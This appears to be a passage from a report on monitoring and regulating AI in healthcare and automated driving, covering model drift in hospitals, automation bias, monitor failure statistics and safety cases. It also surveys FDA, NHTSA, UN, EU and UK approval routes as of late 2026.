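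For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists and other specialists. Nearly all knew that models degrade, and most could describe a failure, but people had usually discovered these failures by chance. One interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

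Owens and colleagues found no well-established monitoring programme, even at large academic centres. Clinicians, IT staff and developers all helped run the models, but nobody was clearly responsible for maintaining them. Hospitals may also have a reason not to monitor their models, since they are not always liable for harm they didn't know about. The researchers found interviewees partly through personal contacts, so the study cannot show how common these problems are. It does explain how a hospital that checks a model only once a year could truthfully answer "yes" on a survey.

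Recalls reveal a different set of problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 FDA-authorised devices. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. A low recall rate is weak evidence of safety if few hospitals are looking for gradual decline in performance. These counts also leave out software like the Epic model, which reached hospitals without FDA authorisation.

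### Language models in live care

A language model that comments on a doctor's notes is harder to monitor than a risk score because it writes free text, which gives no single probability to plot, and may answer the same question differently each time. Fosset and colleagues consider their framework for risk scores necessary but insufficient for such systems.

The main alternative is to have doctors review a sample of cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a study that did this. The clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI ran the study, which covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The software checked clinicians' notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the software. Patients'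 reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly.

Penda also tracked how many visits ended with a red warning still unresolved. A clinic can calculate this number every day at little cost, and managers used it to see where to coach staff who were ignoring warnings. But it measures agreement with the software. If an update made the model wrong about a drug dose and clinicians followed it, the number would stay low. Only the physicians' review could find that error, and a clinic would have to keep paying for that review after the study ended.

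### Clinicians as the fallback

At Michigan in 2020, the clinicians worked well as a safeguard. Nurses see patients directly, so a fault in the model does not affect their judgement, whereas fog can impair both a car's driving network and its monitor. But they noticed the problem because there were too many alerts. The model had produced no alerts for the 1,709 patients it missed in the earlier study, and they could be counted only through a retrospective analysis.

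False alarms weaken the safeguard further. When seven in eight flagged patients don't have sepsis, as in the 2021 study, a nurse who dismisses an alert without much thought will usually be right. The same habit then leads the nurse to dismiss alerts for patients who do have sepsis. A hospital that tracks only AUROC would not notice, because AUROC can stay the same when nobody acts on the alerts.

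Clinicians can also trust a model too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The experimenters planted the errors, and radiologists in a clinic would see fewer of them, which might make them even less watchful.

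Doctors who serve as the fallback for a model also have to keep their skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop. If it caused even half, a hospital that switched off a failing model would be left with worse care than it had before adopting the model. Hospitals could guard against this by having doctors do some procedures without the AI and recording how many growths they find, so that any loss of skill is noticed before a model has to be switched off.

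## Certifying vehicles that depend on a monitor

Regulators have mostly learned how well automated cars work after deployment, as hospitals often do with risk scores. To approve a car before deployment, a regulator has to judge how often the learned controller will fail dangerously and how often the monitor will miss the failure. This is difficult because lists of hazards are incomplete, crashes are rare, the controller and monitor can fail from the same cause, and the software is updated frequently.

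### Conditions that nobody listed

Engineers test a monitor against a list of conditions, but they can't think of every condition or list every combination. If a car's ODD has 20 conditions, such as rain, glare and traffic density, and each has three levels, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. In its July 2026 letter about crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA asked Tesla to describe any poor-visibility conditions that its system cannot recognise. Tesla can answer for the kinds of fog and glare it has tested, but not for conditions its engineers haven't thought of.

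A company can estimate what share of future unusual events will be of types not yet on its list. If its fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 400 of them are the only example of their type so far, the share is about 4%. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate for wartime codebreaking. It doesn't identify the missing types, and it assumes that the fleet keeps driving in similar places, so it fails when a company expands from Phoenix to a city with snow.

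Some failures involve obvious hazards. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a letter of 8 July in which NHTSA told developers that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes and had failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", not a rare edge case. A requirement covering these hazards is still hard to write. A car that stops for every cone will get stuck behind parked utility trucks, but to stop only when cones close its lane, it has to work out which lane they close.

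### The 275-million-mile calculation

A regulator could ignore the list and wait for crash statistics, but deaths are too rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, a company needs enough miles without a death that a fleet with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of matching its record:

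(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F.

In 2013 the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20%, which requires observing about 96 deaths, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

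Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could collect this evidence before launch. That is still true, but a large commercial fleet can collect it afterwards. If 4,000 cars each drive 150 miles a day, they cover 275 million miles in about 15 months.

The formula assumes that F is the same in every mile, and a software change breaks this assumption. Suppose the company releases a new version every two months. Each version then drives about 36 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles show only that the version's death rate is below 8.3 per 100 million miles, a bound more than seven times the human rate. The company can pool the miles from all versions if it can show that no update made the car more dangerous. The pooled evidence is only as good as the tests used to show this, and the next update could still make the car more dangerous.

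Testing the monitor separately runs into the same problem. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1% of dangerous failures, engineers need to see it catch about 300 in a row. If the controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the 100-car test fleet would take almost three and a half years to produce that many. Engineers therefore create failures artificially, for example by adding fog to recorded images or cutting off a sensor. They can create 300 in an afternoon, but only of kinds they have already thought of.

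### When one cause defeats both

With a controller that fails dangerously 10⁻⁴ times an hour and a monitor that misses 1% of failures, it is tempting to multiply the two and get 10⁻⁶ an hour, or one unprotected failure in a million hours. This is correct only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the controller does. Suppose a fraction β of the controller's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as fog on a camera they share. If the monitor misses a fraction m of the others, the rate is

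10⁻⁴ × [β + (1 − β)m].

For β = 20% and m = 1%, this is 10⁻⁴ × (0.20 + 0.008), or about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 21 times the first estimate. The last column assumes that each of the 4,000 cars drives ten hours a day.

| Failures with a shared cause | Unprotected failures per hour | Average time between them in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 days |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 days |
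| 5% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 days |
| 20% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 hours |

A better monitor hardly helps in the last row. If it missed only 0.1% of the other failures instead of 1%, the rate would still be 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. Spending money on a second type of sensor would probably help more than spending it on a better detector for the first.

Separate parts don't necessarily fail independently either. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs were hard for everyone. Two driving networks built by separate teams may likewise both miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at night.

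### A new model with an old threshold

Many monitors score the driving network's internal features, so retraining the network changes the scores even on the same road. In the earlier example, the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, or 36 false alarms an hour. If the scores follow a bell curve and an update raises their average by half a standard deviation, the monitor will raise about 170 false alarms an hour, and the engineers will notice at once.

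If the update lowers the average by the same amount, false alarms fall to about six an hour. The monitor now also gives lower scores to fog, so fewer false alarms don't necessarily make it better. Engineers can easily reset the threshold by running recorded drives through the new network. Measuring missed detections again is harder, because the new network may not fail where the old one did. It may also make the car behave differently and get into situations that aren't in the recordings.

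In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA says that the company's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance, and asks how Tesla defines the term, whether the definition has changed, and how versions of the system compare. A monitor that doesn't depend on the network, such as a roadside visibility sensor or a radar check, stays calibrated through an update, which is a good reason to prefer one where it works.

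### What the standards ask of a monitor

Five technical standards cover different parts of the problem. The last column gives the main demand that each makes of a monitor.

| Standard | Scope | Demand on a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a vehicle's electronics and software | Detect the fault and reach a safe state before it causes harm |
| ISO 21448 | Danger when nothing is broken | Handle known triggers, such as fog, and look for new ones after release |
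| ISO/PAS 8800 | Components that use AI | Justify the training data, detect errors in use and reassess after changes |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Whole Level 3 and Level 4 systems | Recognise a fault or the edge of the ODD and start the fallback |
| UL 4600 | Whole vehicles that drive without human supervision | Back each safety claim with evidence and keep checking it on the road |

ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken camera cable, while ISO 21448 covers "functional insufficiencies," such as a working camera's inability to see through fog. Most failures in this field are functional insufficiencies.

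ISO 26262 is the most quantitative of the five. For the most serious hazards, at least 99% of the relevant hardware failure rate must come from faults that are harmless or covered by a safety mechanism, and random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. Designers may split a strict requirement between two components only if they can show that the components are sufficiently independent. The numerical targets work for electronic parts because engineers know how often such parts fail, but nobody has comparable failure rates for a neural network in fog.

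ISO 21448 divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazards and argue that the unknown ones are rare enough. They can improve a sensor so that a condition no longer triggers a hazard, or exclude the condition from the operational design domain (ODD). If they exclude it, the car needs a reliable way to detect it, and that detector needs the same analysis as the rest of the car.

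ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) are less settled than full ISO standards. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, lists many hazards and mistakes for developers to consider and requires an independent assessment. None of the five sets a minimum detection rate for unfamiliar conditions, and US law does not require carmakers to follow any of them.

### Safety cases and performance indicators

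A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence. For a car in fog, the broad claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk when visibility falls below 50 metres. The narrower claims could include these:

- The monitor detects such fog within one second in at least 99% of encounters, based on test drives, recordings and simulations.
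- The car can then slow down enough to stop within the distance it can see, based on braking tests on wet and dry roads.
- No more than 1% of the camera network's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, based on an analysis of shared parts and tests with deliberate faults.

The argument holds only if these claims together justify the broad one. Here they don't, because none of them covers false alarms or the driver behind. A good reviewer looks for gaps like this as well as weak evidence.

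Companies use safety performance indicators to check the safety case against live driving. In UL 4600, an indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, and the company has to change either the car or the safety case.

For the first claim above, the company could check 100 encounters with fog and treat four or more misses as a warning. This check would have a 2% chance of giving a false warning if the monitor misses 1% of encounters with fog, and a 74% chance of giving a correct one if it misses 5%. It is much faster than waiting for crashes, and the company can repeat it after every update.

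The company needs another source of data, such as weather stations or people who review video, to count the fog banks that the monitor missed. An indicator also tests only its own claim. A car could meet every fog target while driving past stopped school buses, and no indicator would detect this unless somebody had written a claim about school buses.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes a similar internal process. Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or launches new vehicle platforms. Its boards judge the remaining risk against targets set in advance, and the company later checks its predictions against crash data. The freeway software behind Waymo's June recall presumably passed this review, yet cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Outsiders can't tell which claim was wrong or whether an indicator gave any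 warning.

### Approval routes in December 2026

| Route | In force | Pending |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | Self-certification, crash reports, recalls and exemptions | A performance standard for automated driving |
| California | Permits for testing and deployment | Any return of driverless Waymo cars to freeways |
| UN | Regulation 157, for some Level 3 systems | Draft Regulation 185, for automated driving systems generally |
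| EU | Approval of fully automated vehicles under a 2022 regulation | Use of the new UN regulation |
| UK | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in part | Full authorisation scheme, planned for late 2027 |
| China | Pilot approvals and local permits | A national rule based on the UN draft |

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no agency approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, and none yet tests how well software drives. NHTSA intervenes after vehicles are on sale, mainly through investigations and recalls. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems between June and the end of 2025. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had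 contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls.

Cars without manual controls may break rules written for human drivers, in which case their makers need an exemption. Any terms NHTSA attached to an exemption used to be fixed. The agency can now issue an operational authorisation that starts with a small, slow service in one area, and widen or change it later. This is a regime-dependent constraint with the regulator as the monitor. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was the first to receive such a commercial exemption. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that Tesla put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through this process, and that NHTSA opened an investigation.

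A federal driving test is probably years away. NHTSA began work on performance requirements in March 2026, and Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) lists an advance notice, which comes before a formal proposal. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that he wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes, and that officials aim to finish before President Trump's term ends. That certainty requires a fixed list of tests, which could again miss conditions nobody thought to include.

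California adds permits to the federal system. A company needs separate DMV permits to test with a driver, to test without one and to deploy, and another state agency regulates paid rides. Companies must describe their ODD and certify that the car can't drive itself outside it. The DMV doesn't give each car a driving test, but it can narrow or suspend a permit within days, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving.

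Under the UN system, a government authority examines a vehicle type before sale, and other participating countries accept the approval. The new regulation would apply this process to automated driving systems generally. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. In September, officials were still revising the guidance on interpreting it.

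The regulation is legally still a draft, although news coverage often describes it as adopted because a UN forum voted for it on 24 June 2026. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it counts as adopted only if six months pass without objections from more than a fifth of the participating countries. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation, with US support. This second regulation does not approve vehicles by itself, and each country has to write it into national law.

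The EU already has an approval process for driverless cars. Under the Commission's 2022 regulation, a national authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and evidence and can run its own tests. As first adopted, the regulation limited approval to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Each member state still decides where the vehicles may drive.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised car drives and establishes independent inspectors to investigate incidents. The government planned to begin pilot passenger services in spring 2026 and the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

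China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for limited stretches of road in Chongqing and Beijing. Cities license robotaxi services. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative described a national rule that builds on the UN draft with more detailed requirements.

### Flexible safety cases or independent review

Companies want to write their own safety cases because their cars differ and change quickly. A fixed test can be out of date within a year, and manufacturers can tune a product to pass it. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. NHTSA shares some of the companies' view, arguing that fixed exemption terms don't always promote safety because the technology changes so much. Kalra and Paddock called for adaptive regulation ten years ago. Waymo points out that the industry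 has no agreed way to show that a car is ready.

Critics accept that a safety case can be flexible but object when nobody except its author reads it. The main bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require a safety case for each version of a driving system. Bilirakis's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), the February text of the bill, would require manufacturers to give NHTSA the case only if the agency requests it. At a hearing, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the requirements "problematic" for this reason, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Hillary Cain of the carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued at the same hearing for national standards that support "safe and immediate deployment".

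The bill's bigger weakness is arguably that it would let manufacturers leave out how they check software updates, how they monitor cars in service, and which safety performance indicators and thresholds they use. This information would show whether a monitor still works after an update. But the bill would also make companies report their automated mileage every quarter, so outsiders could calculate crash rates that they currently can't.

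The bill would also stop states from regulating cars that have a safety case on file, though states might still be able to regulate cars already in use. If that exception turned out to be narrow, California might lose the power it used to regulate Waymo's freeway driving. A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February.

A separate bill for driverless trucks has much wider support. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that, despite the article's title, only a House committee passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2 in May. The bill would require a safety case showing that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. No manufacturer could show from test mileage alone that its trucks have a death rate no higher than that of human-driven trucks, so much would depend on who judges the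 rest of the evidence. The full House had not voted on either bill by mid-June.

Independent review can fail too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had left many hazards unresolved, that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the independent adviser had approved the work. A reviewer who only reads the company's documents could likewise assume that a robotaxi is safe because it has a good crash record.

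The critics still have the better argument, because a reviewer has alternatives to reading documents or imposing a fixed public test. The reviewer could keep a private set of several hundred recorded failures, chosen without the company's help, and test every new software version on them. If the monitor caught all of about 300 failures, that would support a claim that it misses no more than 1% of failures of those kinds. The reviewer would have to replace the recordings regularly, since a company that learned which ones its monitor had missed could train on similar scenes.

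## Authorising clinical AI whose performance may drift

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, but makers of moderate- or high-risk medical devices usually need the FDA's permission to sell them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged afterwards. This approach suits a risk score less well than a hip implant, because a risk score can become less accurate without anyone changing its code. Much of the software that advises doctors also never undergoes FDA review, because it doesn't legally count as a device.

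### When advice counts as a device

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets all four of these criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
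- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance, currently *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. For example, a single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is also a device.

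Software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options fails the third criterion. Under the new guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The table pairs examples of software covered by this policy with similar software that the FDA still oversees.

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversees as a device |
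|---|---|
| Risk of a future cardiovascular event | Risk of one in the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements |
| Care pathway for chronic low back pain | Care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Report summary based on a radiologist's findings | Report summary based on the image itself |

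Urgency separates the first three pairs. In the FDA slides *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the 24-hour prediction fails the fourth criterion, for which there is no leniency. The FDA reasons that people rely more on automated advice when they have no time to check it.

That is sensible, but more time doesn't help clinicians detect every kind of error. A transplant surgeon with a week to think can check the inputs and read the validation study, but neither shows whether the model's predictions for last year's patients were right. The fourth criterion therefore offers little protection against drift.

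The boundaries are also vague. The guidance treats a 24-hour prediction as a device function but gives no cut-off between that and a "future" event. It also doesn't define "clinically appropriate", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) discusses. Developers therefore have to make the first judgement about their own products. Covington also describes the opposite complaint about the 2022 version, that it added conditions the statute doesn't contain. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA issued the January revision without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

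The FDA gives sepsis alerts as an example of software that counts as a medical device. Yet the Epic model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation, so the guidance classing a product as a device doesn't guarantee that anyone has reviewed it. Models that hospitals build for themselves are also difficult to regulate. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes a proposal by the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb for Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

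Certification rules for electronic health records cover some software that the FDA doesn't, requiring vendors to disclose information about predictive models. But a proposed federal rule would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on decision support, according to *AI Resources* from ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety.

### Permission to change a model in advance

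Manufacturers of devices that need FDA review generally have to return to the agency before making a significant change. For a model that needs regular updates, this can leave patients with the worse version while the company waits for a decision. In 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets the FDA review certain future changes along with the original device.

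The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan for an AI device into three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release each one, including the data it will use and the results the new version must achieve. The impact assessment evaluates the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks. The FDA may also require a plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

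Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, shows what such a protocol can require. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under its plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on test data from patients who didn't appear in the training data. Its developers also had to show that it did no worse than the old version in subgroups, because an overall average can hide poor results in one of them.

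A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covers only the changes it specifies. In *FDA official discusses use cases, limits for device PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2024), the FDA's Jessica Paulsen said plans may not typically be appropriate for changes to a device's indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. A plan also does not allow a model to learn freely from live data.

### Recalibrating for adults, resubmitting for children

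Suppose the FDA has authorised a sepsis score for adults on general wards, with a plan that allows the manufacturer to recalibrate it for a hospital. The permitted correction multiplies each patient's predicted odds of sepsis by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The score triggers an alert at a predicted risk of 15%.

One hospital then adopts new catheter rules that prevent many infections. Of its next 4,000 patients, the score gives 3,200 a risk of 5% and 800 a risk of 30%, so it predicts 400 cases of sepsis, but only 240 occur. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and the monitor raises an alarm.

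Staff first have to rule out that the score's own alerts prevented the missing cases. If they did, lowering the predictions might withdraw treatment from patients who were benefiting from it. If the catheter rules are the cause, multiplying each patient's predicted odds by 0.54 brings the predicted total down to about 240. A risk of 30% becomes 19%, and a risk of 5% becomes just under 3%. The factor is within the permitted range, so the manufacturer can test the correction under its protocol and release it without a new submission.

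The protocol has to test the alerts as well as the probabilities. If the alert threshold were 20% instead of 15%, this correction would be just as accurate on average but would stop every alert, because no patient's corrected risk would be above 19%.

Testing also takes time, because at 50 sepsis cases a month the hospital needs more than two months to collect 120 new cases. With that many, it could estimate a sensitivity of 80% only to within about seven percentage points. While it tests, the hospital needs a fallback, such as showing the score with a warning that it overestimates risk.

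Suppose the hospital wants to use the score on its children's ward. A heart rate that is alarming in an adult can be normal in a toddler, so the score raises too many alerts. The manufacturer might find that multiplying the score by 0.6 makes the total number of predicted cases correct. But the FDA authorised the score for adults, and the same arithmetic would now extend it to a different use. The manufacturer needs a new submission with evidence from children, including evidence that the score ranks them correctly. Until then, the software could block scoring for anyone under 18, which would be safer than relying on staff to remember that the label covers only adults.

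A change in the patient population does not always require a submission. If the adult wards begin admitting more cancer patients, the score is still being used as authorised, even though it may perform worse. The device's stated use sets the legal boundary, so a hospital can stay within it while changes in the data cause serious drift.

### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues counted these plans in a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). They identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

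The researchers also checked what manufacturers had disclosed about the 43 plans.

| Element | Plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

The gaps are probably more in the public summaries than in the plans themselves, since the FDA sees documents that the public doesn't. But a hospital that can't find out how a manufacturer tests updates can't judge whether the tests involved patients like its own. Among the devices with a notification plan, 70% notified users through changes to the label or instructions, which a doctor who has used a product for two years is unlikely to reread. Only 33% used a notice in the software's interface.

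Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers have not been identified. The low uptake doesn't mean that 95% of manufacturers neglect their models, because some may have no significant change in mind, and a company can't write a plan until it knows what it will want to change. Drift often takes forms that nobody predicted, so even a good plan would have covered only part of what happened to hospital models in 2020.

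### Monitoring after authorisation

A plan for changing a model helps little if nobody notices that the model needs changing. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance covering the whole life of AI devices. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* includes excerpts in which the agency says that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. Whether they must submit the plan depends on the route to market.

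| Route | Typical device | Monitoring plan |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, similar to one already on sale | Generally not required |
| De Novo classification | New type, low or moderate risk | May be necessary |
| Premarket approval | High risk | May be a condition of approval |

The exception for 510(k) devices applies when monitoring is a "special control", an extra requirement that the FDA sets for a particular type of device. The FDA can create one when it authorises the first device of a new type, and later devices of that type have to meet it. Manufacturers can also volunteer a monitoring plan in any submission.

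Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, for which the FDA generally doesn't require a plan. All manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but gradual drift seldom produces an event that anyone recognises as a malfunction. If a score begins to miss one more sepsis patient in every 20, each missed case looks like one that was hard to spot.

The guidance is still a draft. The FDA had it on a lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027.

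In September 2025 the FDA also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* lists six topics, including performance metrics, sources of data, and what should trigger further evaluation. The agency acknowledged that tests on old data and fixed benchmarks don't predict how a device will perform in a changing hospital. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

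A year later, the request had produced no new monitoring requirement. The clearest practical step since then is ECRI's contract to monitor how AI devices perform in hospitals, announced on 3 December 2026 (ECRI, 2026). Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data and publish dashboards and evaluations. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so useful results are probably at least a year away. Hospitals that join may also be better at monitoring than those that don't, so the dashboards may make the devices look safer than they are.

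In its 2026 funding law, Congress ordered the FDA to report on any legal changes the agency would need to oversee AI devices after deployment. According to the Congressional Research Service, groups still disagree, with some seeking new powers for the agency and others calling its existing ones adequate.

The FDA is also working out how to regulate generative AI, which is harder to monitor than a risk score. By June 2026 the agency appeared not to have authorised any generative AI devices. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on their risks, premarket evaluation and monitoring. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments giving conflicting advice.

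### Software that acts by itself

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the discussion paper rates risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach. The FDA already treats devices that act independently more strictly in one established area, closed-loop control.

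A physiologic closed-loop device measures something in the body, such as blood pressure, and adjusts treatment without waiting for a clinician. In its 2023 guidance on these devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to analyse what happens when a sensor, the control software or the treatment fails. It also asks them to design fallback modes, including how the device enters and leaves them, and to test whether users can take over. A nurse who has not adjusted a drug by hand for six hours may not know why the device set the current rate, just as a driver who has been reading while the car drove itself may not know what is happening on the road.

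Automated insulin delivery has legally binding special controls. The FDA created them in 2019, when it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ as the first "interoperable automated glycemic controller", software that calculates insulin doses and commands a separate pump. The manufacturer of such a controller has to:

- provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic use
- show that users can operate the controller safely
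- specify which sensors and pumps may connect to it
- keep treatment safe when communication fails and when it returns
- record commands, alarms and malfunctions
- agree with the makers of connected devices who will investigate problems after sale.

The FDA can also require data collection after sale to look for rare harms. These rules cover several failures seen in autonomous vehicles on the road, especially lost connections and unclear responsibility. They don't set a maximum insulin dose or an acceptable rate of low glucose. The manufacturer proposes insulin limits, and the FDA judges whether the evidence for them is good enough.

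A decision-support product can avoid much of this by leaving the final decision to a doctor. This makes a real difference if the doctor checks the advice. But if doctors approve nearly everything, a product that only recommends a dose may affect patients almost as directly as one that delivers the dose, with much less evidence to support its use.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU medical device law puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and a private organisation called a notified body has to assess it before sale. The law has no general exemption for advice that a doctor can review. It puts closed-loop systems in the highest-risk class, III, whereas the US special controls place insulin controllers in the moderate-risk class.

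EU manufacturers must also have a post-market surveillance plan for every device and, for class IIb and III devices, update a safety report at least once a year. These requirements are firmer than the FDA's draft advice, but they don't prescribe how to measure drift. A plan that depends mainly on complaints would miss many failures, because users are unlikely to notice when an alert fails to appear.

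The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, a category that includes most AI devices that a notified body has to assess. Manufacturers will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The Act applies in stages:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | August 2025 |
| High-risk requirements for medical devices | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

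EU hospitals therefore can't yet rely on the Act's high-risk rules, which may change before they apply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, so that its detailed requirements would not apply to them directly.

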